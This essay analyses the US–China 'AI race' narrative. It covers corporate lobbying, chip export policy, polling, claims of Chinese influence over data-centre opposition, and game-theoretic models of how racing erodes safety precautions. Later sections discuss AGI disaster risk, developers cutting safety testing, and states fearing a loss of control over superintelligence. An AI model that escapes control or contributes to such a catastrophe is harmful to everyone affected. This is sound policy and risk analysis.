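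OpenAI also used the race narrative early. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified before the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. He said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" who had different rules. A press photographer photographed his notes, which included an answer to use if a senator proposed breaking up the company: "US tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies."

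Zuckerberg had a point about Chinese privacy law in 2018, when it was weak. But in the first week of November 2021, a new Chinese law began requiring companies to get separate consent for sensitive data such as face scans, and Facebook announced it was shutting down its face-recognition system. The antitrust argument also became weaker. In 2019, Facebook's Sheryl Sandberg said that nobody was going to break up China's big technology companies. Beijing didn't break up Alibaba, but in 2021 it fined the company $2.8 billion for abusing its market power.

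By then the argument had come to be about national security. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google published a paper on the security dangers of four antitrust bills, and twelve former defence and intelligence officials signed a similar letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that the big technology companies funded or were linked to. Congress passed none of the bills. President Biden had rejected the reasoning in a July 2021 executive order, which said the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home.

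Elected politicians also promoted the race narrative without prompting from companies. The Intercept noted in 2019 that Pete Buttigieg had used the first Democratic presidential debate to warn that China could soon "run circles around us" in AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, a 2026 analysis of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, found that executives and senators both believed American companies were building technology that promoted American values.

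### California's safety bill

SB 1047, introduced in California in 2024, was the first American bill that would have required companies to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has stakes in many AI companies, paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI".

This assumed that testing would slow American developers while their Chinese competitors faced nothing similar. But the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, pointed out that it covered any developer doing business in California, including foreign ones. China had also required security assessments for public chatbots since August 2023, although mainly to keep forbidden political content out of their answers.

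Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He said he objected because it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them for anything risky. Opponents had also made many arguments besides the one about China, so the veto is poor evidence that the China argument worked. In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead". Newsom still signed a lighter safety law that year.

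### OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan

In March 2025 OpenAI responded to the White House's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Transformer found that the submission mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and finds similar language in Google's submission.

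Some of OpenAI's requests were clearly relevant to competition with China. A country that takes years to approve a power line will build data centres more slowly than one that takes months. The connection is weaker for copyright. OpenAI wanted developers to be free to train on copyrighted works without permission, and argued that Chinese developers would use the works regardless. Congress could remove American developers' disadvantage by letting them use any work for a fixed fee. OpenAI would have to pay, but it would not lose access to any data. Trump made the same comparison with China when he presented the plan in July, though the plan did not address copyright.

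Companies have since taken the story to voters. The Texas Tribune (2026) described an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, that didn't mention AI but said he supported investment in technology to "defeat China". Its sponsor belonged to Leading the Future, a political fundraising network whose backers include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. An offshoot of the network, Build American AI, doesn't have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). International Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* cites a WIRED report that Build American AI was paying social media influencers to promote American AI and warn about Chinese AI.

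### One story, opposite policies

The Biden administration used the race to justify denying chips to China. After ChatGPT's release, some of its senior officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would keep a lasting advantage, which gave them a reason to restrict China's access to chips. In its last days, in January 2025, the administration extended the controls to most of the world with a framework that sorted countries into three tiers, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts.

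The Trump administration kept the race narrative but changed what counted as winning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack". If market share decides the race, refusing to sell chips makes the United States more likely to lose. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would drop Biden's framework, and in January 2026 began reviewing sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the change partly to technology companies that could no longer profit from the controls and wanted foreign markets. Washington then tightened the rules on overseas data centres in November 2026, still with the aim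 of beating China.

Companies disagree just as much about what the race requires. The table is based mainly on Transformer's account.

| Company | What it wanted, in order to beat China | What it stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir, Scale AI | More military spending on AI | Defence contracts |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Meta | No state safety laws | Fewer rules for their products or investments |
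| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | Looser chip controls | More customers |
| OpenAI | Faster data-centre construction, wider government use of AI, looser copyright rules | Lower costs and more sales |

The race narrative can't settle the dispute between Anthropic and Nvidia, because either company can tell it truthfully or falsely. A government has to decide what it is racing towards before it can draw any recommendation from the narrative.

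### Who pays the advocates and the critics

Much of the research behind the Biden policy came from the think tanks CSET and RAND. Both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funded fellowships that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies, once gave OpenAI $30 million, and has close ties to Anthropic. Transformer discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder and supports the centre that employs Liu. The same foundation has therefore funded influential advocates of containing China and a prominent critique of the story they told.

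Trump's advisers have ties to a different group of investors. Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was a managing director at Scale AI. Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Among the critics, both directors of AI Now had advised the Federal Trade Commission, the antitrust agency whose work they defend against the China argument.

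### Useful, insincere or false

There is very strong evidence that the race narrative serves the interests of those who promote it. This does not prove that they disbelieve the narrative or that it is false, though critics often conflate these three claims.

A financial motive for making a claim doesn't prove that the claim is false. In the missile gap debate, the US Army and Navy had as much money at stake in their estimates of Soviet missiles as the Air Force did, yet their estimates were the closest to the truth.

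A speaker's motive for making a claim makes their testimony less informative, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that China is racing to AGI. A neutral expert would say so 95% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so hearing it from that expert should raise the analyst's estimate to 67%. A company that needs government contracts might say so 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, so hearing it from the company should raise the estimate only to 34%.

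Sincerity is harder to judge, and a financial stake can be evidence for or against it. Leopold Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that the free world's survival depended on winning the race, then started an investment fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. He profits if others believe him, but he may also have invested this way because he believes it himself. Anthropic gave up revenue in September 2025 when it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies, which suggests that it believes at least part of the narrative. The official's remark about a "sales pitch" is evidence of insincerity in one case, although Altman may have believed a bad report. Research into American lobbying cannot establish whether the race exists, because that depends on what China is doing.

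### Older stories about China

Lobbying also can't fully explain the change in American attitudes, because that change began before AI companies took up the subject. Bode, Ducci and Lee (2025), in *Narrating and Practising the US–China “Tech War”*, analysed official American statements on technology and China from January 2009 to March 2024. Early in the period, officials mostly assumed that trade would make both countries richer and conflict less likely. From Barack Obama's second term, which began in 2013, they increasingly described it as a danger.

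In the later statements, officials repeated four stories: that national strength depends on technological leadership, that some industries are too strategic to leave to the market, that foreign supply chains are a weakness, and that democracies are competing with autocracies. Bode and colleagues argue that nobody planned the shift. In their account, many officials, analysts and academics repeated and adjusted these stories until restrictions came to seem like common sense. They offer this explanation as an alternative to the view that a rising China made rivalry unavoidable.

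Their study shows that the narrative changed gradually and under presidents of both parties, which fits poorly with the idea that Silicon Valley persuaded Washington to adopt it within a few years. The study provides weaker evidence that the narrative caused the policies, because China was also becoming richer, better armed and more technologically capable during those years. Officials would have talked about China differently even if they were only describing what they saw. Some cooperation also continues. In December 2024 the American and Chinese governments extended their 1979 agreement on scientific cooperation for five years.

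McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, finds a still older source in racist fears of Asia and in Samuel Huntington's theory that future conflicts would be between civilisations. This helps to explain why some American accounts portray Chinese people as a single obedient mass, able to copy but not to invent. A related stereotype is that they don't care about privacy. AI Now cites Chinese consumers' protests against facial recognition to counter it, although the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who made his career partly in China, has made a milder version of the claim. Prejudice makes some bad evidence easier to believe, though the Soviet case shows that a technology scare can happen without it. Americans who expected only imitation from China were badly placed to foresee DeepSeek.

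### What Chinese audiences hear

Chinese state media also describe a competition with the United States, but more as a test of self-reliance than as a race to superintelligence. In an article for People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, China's economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. In June 2025 the same newspaper ran a front-page interview with Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, who said that the United States had exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that Huawei's best chips were still a generation behind American ones. The interview could reassure Chinese readers that the country would manage without American chips, and it gave American officials, who were negotiating over trade that week, reason to think they had less to fear.

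People in China disagree about where AI should go. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, doubts that larger language models will produce it and thinks an intelligent system must be able to act in the physical world. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, also believes that AGI needs a body. In July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly questioned whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Graham Webster of Stanford told Transformer that he doesn't see the "epic, messianic narrative" of American AGI companies in most Chinese discussion. But Chinese writers can argue about technical routes and wasteful investment much more freely than about whether the party's goals are right, so some dissent may go unpublished.

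Chinese outlets present their country's AI to foreign audiences as cheap, open and available to all, and they publicise American difficulties. For example, state media promoted China's AI industry by repackaging Wall Street Journal reports about delays to American data centres (Richards, 2026, *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*).

### Did China turn Americans against data centres?

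In 2026 some American politicians and investors began to blame China for local opposition to data centres. Kevin O'Leary, the main investor in a planned 40,000-acre project in Utah, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that organisers of protests against it were proxies for the Chinese government. He later said he had no evidence, and now faces a defamation suit. In June Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate a foreign campaign led by the Chinese Communist Party. According to his letter, published by his office, foreign-funded charities tied to the campaign had reportedly given American advocacy groups more than $2 billion, a figure that covers far more than data centres. He also said that Americans had valid concerns about energy costs (Senator Cotton's office, 2026).

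Covert Chinese activity does exist. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes ChatGPT users, probably in China, who wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese asking for posts by invented Americans criticising data centres. Another group, described in OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026), produced cartoons against American trade policy and also used ChatGPT to edit its work reports. OpenAI found no sign of the posts reaching a wide audience. This finding is more telling because the company needs data centres and so has an interest in discrediting their opponents. *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* quotes the finding and a researcher who says that domestic groups are leading the online debate.

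In August the social network X reported 200,000 accounts that it suspected of belonging to Chinese influence operations. According to *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026), only 200 of them (0.1%) had posted about data centres and energy in a way that might manipulate the debate. X's owner, Elon Musk, has an AI business that depends on data centres. The security firm Alethea found Russian, Chinese and Iranian outlets amplifying opposition to data centres, but told Richards that claiming to have measured the effect "would be dishonest". Most of what it found was accurate American journalism that the outlets had translated or reposted.

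The strongest evidence for the allegation is financial. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, acknowledges that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party funds networks of fringe American activist groups, and that some of these groups have helped to block data centres in one or two places. Masley has often defended AI against environmental critics, so his scepticism about the larger claim isn't partisan. *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* (Owen, 2026), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues the opposite side. It stresses that Beijing subsidises data centres at home while party-linked actors amplify opposition to American ones. This contrast shows that Beijing has a motive, but not that the amplification has had an effect.

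The change in opinion is also far too large for the known campaigns to explain. In a University of Pennsylvania survey in August, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points, or about 30 million adults, since February and March. Opponents were turning up at council meetings, and officials of both parties were backing moratoriums. The opposition may well suit Beijing, but the opponents can still be sincere and correct, just as the AI race can be real while also benefiting Nvidia.

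### What the public accepts

In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested whether hearing the race story changes the policies people support. In June 2018 they surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling firm YouGov. They randomly assigned people to read a nationalist message about staying ahead of China, a warning about the dangers of an arms race, an appeal to common humanity, or no message. Everyone then rated two policies: investing more in military AI, and working hard with China to avoid an arms race.

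On average, people mildly supported both military investment and cooperation. Support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other (a correlation of −0.05), so most people did not see a choice between them. The nationalist message changed little. The warning about an arms race reduced average agreement with military investment by about 27%, but did not significantly increase support for cooperation. One short paragraph is a poor substitute for years of news coverage, and the nationalist message may have had little effect because people had already absorbed it. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, so it is better evidence that people can support both policies than of what Americans think now.

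A spring 2025 Gallup survey, co-sponsored by Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, points the same way. In it, 79% of Americans said it was important for their country to have more advanced AI than other countries. But 80% wanted to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development. Americans can evidently accept the race narrative without accepting the deregulation that companies use it to justify. But the question about rules mentioned only slower development. Pollsters could learn much more about how the argument works by adding "and China might take the lead" for a random half of respondents.

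People outside the United States and China have less reason to see themselves in a two-country race. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Officials may also resist the race narrative. Aspen Digital's *Strategic Reorientation on AI Competition with China* (2025) describes a British policy discussion whose participants thought Britain could not outcompete China and should avoid talk of a "technology arms race".

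In a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 87% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Trust in AI is not a direct measure of wanting to beat America, and Chinese respondents may also give the answer they think is politically safe. Researchers can reduce this second problem with a list experiment. Each person in one group reports how many of four harmless statements they agree with, and each person in another group does the same for those four plus a sensitive one. Nobody reveals which statements they chose. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement. Political scientists who used this method in China in the 2010s found that direct questions overstated support for the government by roughly 25 percentage points.

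Survey answers are also a poor guide to what people will give up for the things they say they want. A respondent can favour both safety rules and American leadership without giving up anything, and may never have thought about either before the survey. In *International AI Narratives Research*, Stone studied 300,000 words by politicians, companies, advocates and the public in the EU, Britain and the United States, and found that race, journey, war and building metaphors dominated. He worries that the public has adopted the industry's view of AI, but people who say "AI race" may have picked up the phrase without the view.

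Voters who care about AI may have to give up something else they want in order to vote on it. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterms, while groups favouring safety rules did well. It also concluded that AI had decided few contests outside some local elections and ballot measures, so the industry's losses may have had little to do with voters' views on the race with China.

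## How belief in a race changes the incentive to be careful

The race narrative can influence the small number of people who choose how carefully to develop AI, even though it may have decided few elections. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the dangers of talking about a race, running one and winning one. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it crowds out discussion of what AI should be for. An actual race can make war more likely and lead developers to cut corners on safety. Winning could give one state or company far too much power over everyone else.

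Talk of a race can also start one, since governments act on what they believe about each other. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. After the war, Einstein said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail (quoted in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*).

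### When defence looks like attack

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and prompt it to respond. Tanks, for example, worry neighbouring states more than minefields do because tanks can be used to invade. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

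AI is often hard to classify as defensive or offensive. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that Firefox's developers used the company's Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. That was a defensive use, but attackers can exploit the same kind of bug. The paper also quotes a Chinese security analyst who compared the model to "a fully automatic Gatling gun" in the hands of the other side.

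Even caution can look threatening. A government that distrusts the United States could think Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public to hide a weapon. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest danger is the race itself or the period before AGI, when neither side is sure what the other has.

### Fear of the rival and hope of the prize

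Suppose two states each choose between developing AI carefully and rushing. The table shows one state's payoffs, and its rival faces the same payoffs with the roles reversed.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| State is careful | 4 | 0 |
| State rushes | 3 | 2 |

Both states like mutual care best. But a careful state does badly if its rival rushes, so its choice depends on p, the chance it gives to the rival being careful. Care is worth 4p on average, and rushing is worth

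3p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + p

so care is better only if p is above two-thirds. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma has the same structure, but there a state needed only 11% confidence, because they made mutual restraint ten times as valuable as a mutual race.

A narrative can change p, the probability the state assigns to its rival being careful. At a p of 75%, care is worth 3 and rushing 2.75. If reports of a secret Chinese or American crash programme lower p to 60%, care is worth 2.4 and rushing 2.6, so the state rushes, even if the reports are false. Once the rival sees this, it will rush too, and the people who spread the reports will appear to have been right. Each state then gets 2 instead of the 4 it would have got if both had been careful.

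A narrative can also change how much the state expects to gain. Suppose officials come to believe that the winner takes everything, and so raise the value of rushing alone from 3 to 6. Rushing is now worth

6p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + 4p

which is more than 4p whatever p is. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, and both states rush. The change comes well before 6. If rushing alone is worth 3.5, a state must be more than 80% sure of its rival to be careful, and once it is worth 4, no confidence short of certainty is enough.

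Inspectors who report that a rival is being careful can reassure a state that is rushing out of fear, but not one that believes in a winner-takes-all prize, because that state sees a careful rival as an opportunity. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the second case fits the familiar argument that "they" will build AGI if "we" don't. Politicians who use the argument rarely say whether they fear the rival or want the prize. They also cannot choose who hears them, so a speech meant to win American votes for AI spending may lead Beijing to think the United States is less likely to be careful.

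Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, break the gain from rushing into parts that officials could argue about. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. At equal speed each has an even chance of being first, while a careful country with a rushing rival has a smaller chance, x. If either rushes, both pay a cost c for the added danger. Rushing against a careful rival then pays if

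(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 30%. Rushing improves a country's chance of winning by only 20 percentage points, so it is worth 0.2 × 80, or 16, and a shared cost of 18 is enough to deter it. If officials decide that the loser will get nothing, B falls to 0, rushing is worth 0.2 × 100, or 20, and the same cost is no longer enough.

In this model, a country always does best to rush if its rival is rushing, because it incurs c whether or not it rushes. This is because the model assumes that a second rushing country adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation, and it is an important one, since two careless projects would presumably be more dangerous than one.

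Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds, with AI bringing in ordinary returns until AGI arrives. In this version, the belief that AGI is close can by itself make it harder to keep both countries careful. Suppose rushing has a net benefit of 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, both countries will stay careful only if careful development earns 0.67 more per round than rushing. If the chance is 50%, it must earn 6 more. In practice, careful development may earn less than rushing, at least for a while. The threat of retaliation can still restrain both countries, but only if they expect enough later rounds for retaliation to hurt.

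### How careless the winner will be

The best-known model of an AI race lets each team decide how careful to be, instead of choosing only between care and haste. It comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, and works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ.
2. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
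3. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 1 − e if another team's does. Here e is enmity, and at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

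Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given the others' choices. If μ is large, skill mostly decides who wins, so a team gains little by reducing safety. If μ is close to 0, a team can get ahead only by reducing safety, so the teams take almost no precautions.

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ set at 2. At that value, complete safety would cancel out all the capability of an average team.

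| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and the race narrative increases enmity by describing a rival's success as a catastrophe. Adding teams can also raise the danger, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking in deciding who wins. The winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

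Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1. A team that knows nothing about its own strength has an even chance of winning. Lowering its safety level by 0.1 raises that chance by about five percentage points, but it also raises the risk of disaster by ten percentage points in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects cancel out, so the team has no reason to be less careful.

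Suppose the teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.4. If each knows only its own, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and wins with a 25% chance of disaster. If each also knows the other's, the stronger team sees that it can give up only its lead of 0.1 to precautions without tempting the other team to overtake it. It therefore chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. But if the weaker team's capability is 0.3, the leader sees that it is far ahead and chooses complete safety. Knowing the other team's capability therefore lowers the risk when the gap is wide but raises it when the gap is narrow, and with these numbers it raises the risk on average.

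### Luck and desperate laggards

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues add "decisiveness", which measures how strongly performance determines the winner. At a decisiveness of 1, a state whose performance is 0.1 better than its rival's wins 52% of the time. At 10 it wins 73% of the time, and at 50 more than 99%. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, so states are more careful.

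Luck also changes the result about information. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, two states are safer when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless decisiveness exceeds about 6. Above that level, the danger of learning that the race is close outweighs the benefit of learning that the gap is wide. They also find that states take less care when the loser's mistakes can cause a disaster as well as the winner's, because each state's precautions then remove only part of the risk.

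Decisiveness may rise as researchers learn what a technology requires. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and American and British officials could see how additional money would bring a bomb closer. If AI follows the same pattern, the incentive to cut corners will be strongest near the end of the race.

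The paper's other historical cases are less convincing. Emery-Xu and colleagues count the missile race of the late 1950s as dangerous because the United States thought it was far behind and could not see what the Soviet Union had. But the race mainly led to a larger arsenal, whereas a "disaster" in their model is an accident caused by too little care.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which each state's knowledge grows at random intervals. In every period, a state can wait, deploy a modest version of the technology that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A disaster is worse for both states than losing, and a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology safely. Waiting is therefore attractive if the rival also waits.

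They find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. Runners who are level may not risk cheating, and those hopelessly behind give up. A runner who is behind but could still win by cheating is the most tempted to do it. Similarly, a laggard in a technology race gambles on its inferior technology if it is very hostile to the leader and the technology has a decent chance of working. The leader may then take more risks too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard is weak or only moderately hostile, it waits, and the race becomes more dangerous only when it catches up.

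Safety research can also backfire in this model, because a safer technology is more tempting to deploy. A draft of the paper gives an example with fairly low enmity. If the most powerful version carries a risk of more than about 20% per attempt, both states hold back until one of them learns more. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy it at once. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. Once both states are deploying the technology, further reductions help by making each attempt safer, so the example supports finishing safety research rather than avoiding it.

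### What people do when they race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a simplified AI race. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. A player who kept choosing Unsafe built up a risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

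The 60% and 90% maximum-risk groups did not differ significantly in how safely they played, although the researchers had expected more caution at the higher risk. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices, but the rival's last move did. In an analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 people, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80% higher if the rival had just done so, enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. This fits the two-state game, in which each side is careful only if it expects the other to be.

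The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both sides had just played safely, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed.

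The experiment didn't include the risk of a shared disaster, because an unlucky player harmed nobody else. It also didn't test the effect of the race narrative, because everyone played the same race. To test that, researchers could give all pairs identical payoffs, tell half of them that they were rivals in a race and the other half that they were developing a technology side by side, and check whether the first group took more risks.

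Policy simulations are more realistic, but their results are harder to measure. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported in 2025 on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game whose players run governments and AI companies. Players repeatedly raced and repeatedly made international agreements, which often proved fragile. These findings are the impressions of the people who ran the game, and its rules assume that very powerful AI is possible. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants discuss an AGI crisis in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. Such meetings can show which arguments people use under pressure, but not how often real governments would rush.

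### States, companies or neither

Most of these models have two players, usually understood as the United States and China. Abraham and colleagues assume that each country decides how quickly its developers move, but in the United States, companies mostly decide that themselves. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, acknowledges that private companies and smaller states could be players too.

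In the models, states and companies would also differ in number and enmity. Two superpowers may regard each other's success as a catastrophe. Companies are more numerous but less hostile, since an engineer at Google is unlikely to think that a working Anthropic model is as bad as a disaster. In the table of disaster risks, two fully informed teams with an enmity of 1 have a 42% chance of disaster, and five with an enmity of 0.5 have a 45% chance. These percentages are not literal estimates, but competition among five companies could be as dangerous as a bitter rivalry between two states.

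Models of an AI race depart most clearly from reality in assuming that safety only slows a developer down. Reliable AI systems sell better, and a company whose product causes harm can lose business or face lawsuits. These incentives, which the models leave out, give companies a reason to prevent small accidents, but much less reason to prevent a disaster so large that no court or customer would be left to punish them.

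Companies seem to watch each other's precautions. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, when it had once allowed months. People familiar with the change blamed competition, while OpenAI credited more efficient testing. In the same month OpenAI made some of its caution conditional on that of other developers, as in the two-state game. Under its revised safety rules, it could relax some requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

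In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. Whenever the better AI is ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Even if they pause, the danger continues until safety research catches up.

Suppose racing at full speed makes both firms' profits grow by 20% a year, and safety research moves half as fast. Two firms tied at the safe level would then both earn more by staying at that level than by racing if racing carried a risk equivalent to more than about 10% a year. The firms in the model care only about their own profits. A government that also counted lives would want them to slow down at a much lower risk.

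A firm that prefers a slower pace may still not slow down, because its rival may not follow. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when risk is low, and only restraint is stable when risk is high. At intermediate risk, either can be stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A race narrative could do the most damage at this level of risk, by making both firms expect a race that neither needs.

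They also find that restraint is harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can then build a large lead before its rival responds. *Racing to the Precipice* warns about too much information, but teams in that model choose their safety level once, whereas these firms can watch each other and react. Since AI companies release models every few months, the second assumption is more realistic, and it favours openness about unreleased models.

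In July 2026, according to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to develop the ability to slow automated AI research through international coordination. Amodei (2026) then called for slower improvement in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, partly because commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf also points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow.

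It is unclear from these statements which game the companies are in. Mutual care beats mutual rushing in a prisoner's dilemma too, so even a company that would always rush without a rule has reason to want one that binds everyone. A company slowing down on its own would be better evidence. But Anthropic still had the highest-scoring public model in early December, and Amodei had promised only that progress would "still seem fast".

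### When a lead makes development safer

If close races are dangerous, one answer is for one side to gain a large lead. Anthropic argues in its paper on competition with China that companies in a close race will release models without prudent testing and that governments will hesitate to regulate them. It wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, mainly through tighter chip controls. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such controls, but *Racing to the Precipice* supports the basic logic, since in its model a leader who knows it is far ahead chooses complete safety.

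A lead does little for safety unless the leader uses it to slow down. *Against racing to AGI* explains why, using a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which development is safe as long as AI's capabilities stay within the range that developers can handle. AI systems can help extend that range, but if a new generation replaces the last one after six months instead of twelve, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work. Anthropic also writes that the contest with China has no finish line. If so, the leader may never feel able to slow down.

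The lead must also be over the nearest competitor. An American company that is two years ahead of every Chinese lab but one month ahead of another American company has only a month to spare. The US government could let companies use the national lead by requiring all American developers to take the same precautions. Without such a rule, chip controls against China would leave the race among American companies as close as before.

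The laggard's choice also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they race. When the states are nearly level, fear of the other's victory tends to make both race. When one is well ahead and fears a loss of control, it may pause while the other races to overtake it. If both fear a loss of control enough, both pause. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the model doesn't assume that states will choose a ban.

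A lead is therefore safest when the laggard is too weak to gamble, doesn't feel desperate, or shares the leader's fear of an uncontrolled AI. Chip controls might leave Chinese laboratories too far behind to gamble, or they might create the capable but frustrated laggard that Stafford and colleagues warn about. A country that sees the controls as an attempt to hold it back permanently is also likely to become more hostile, and greater hostility never makes the race safer in their model.

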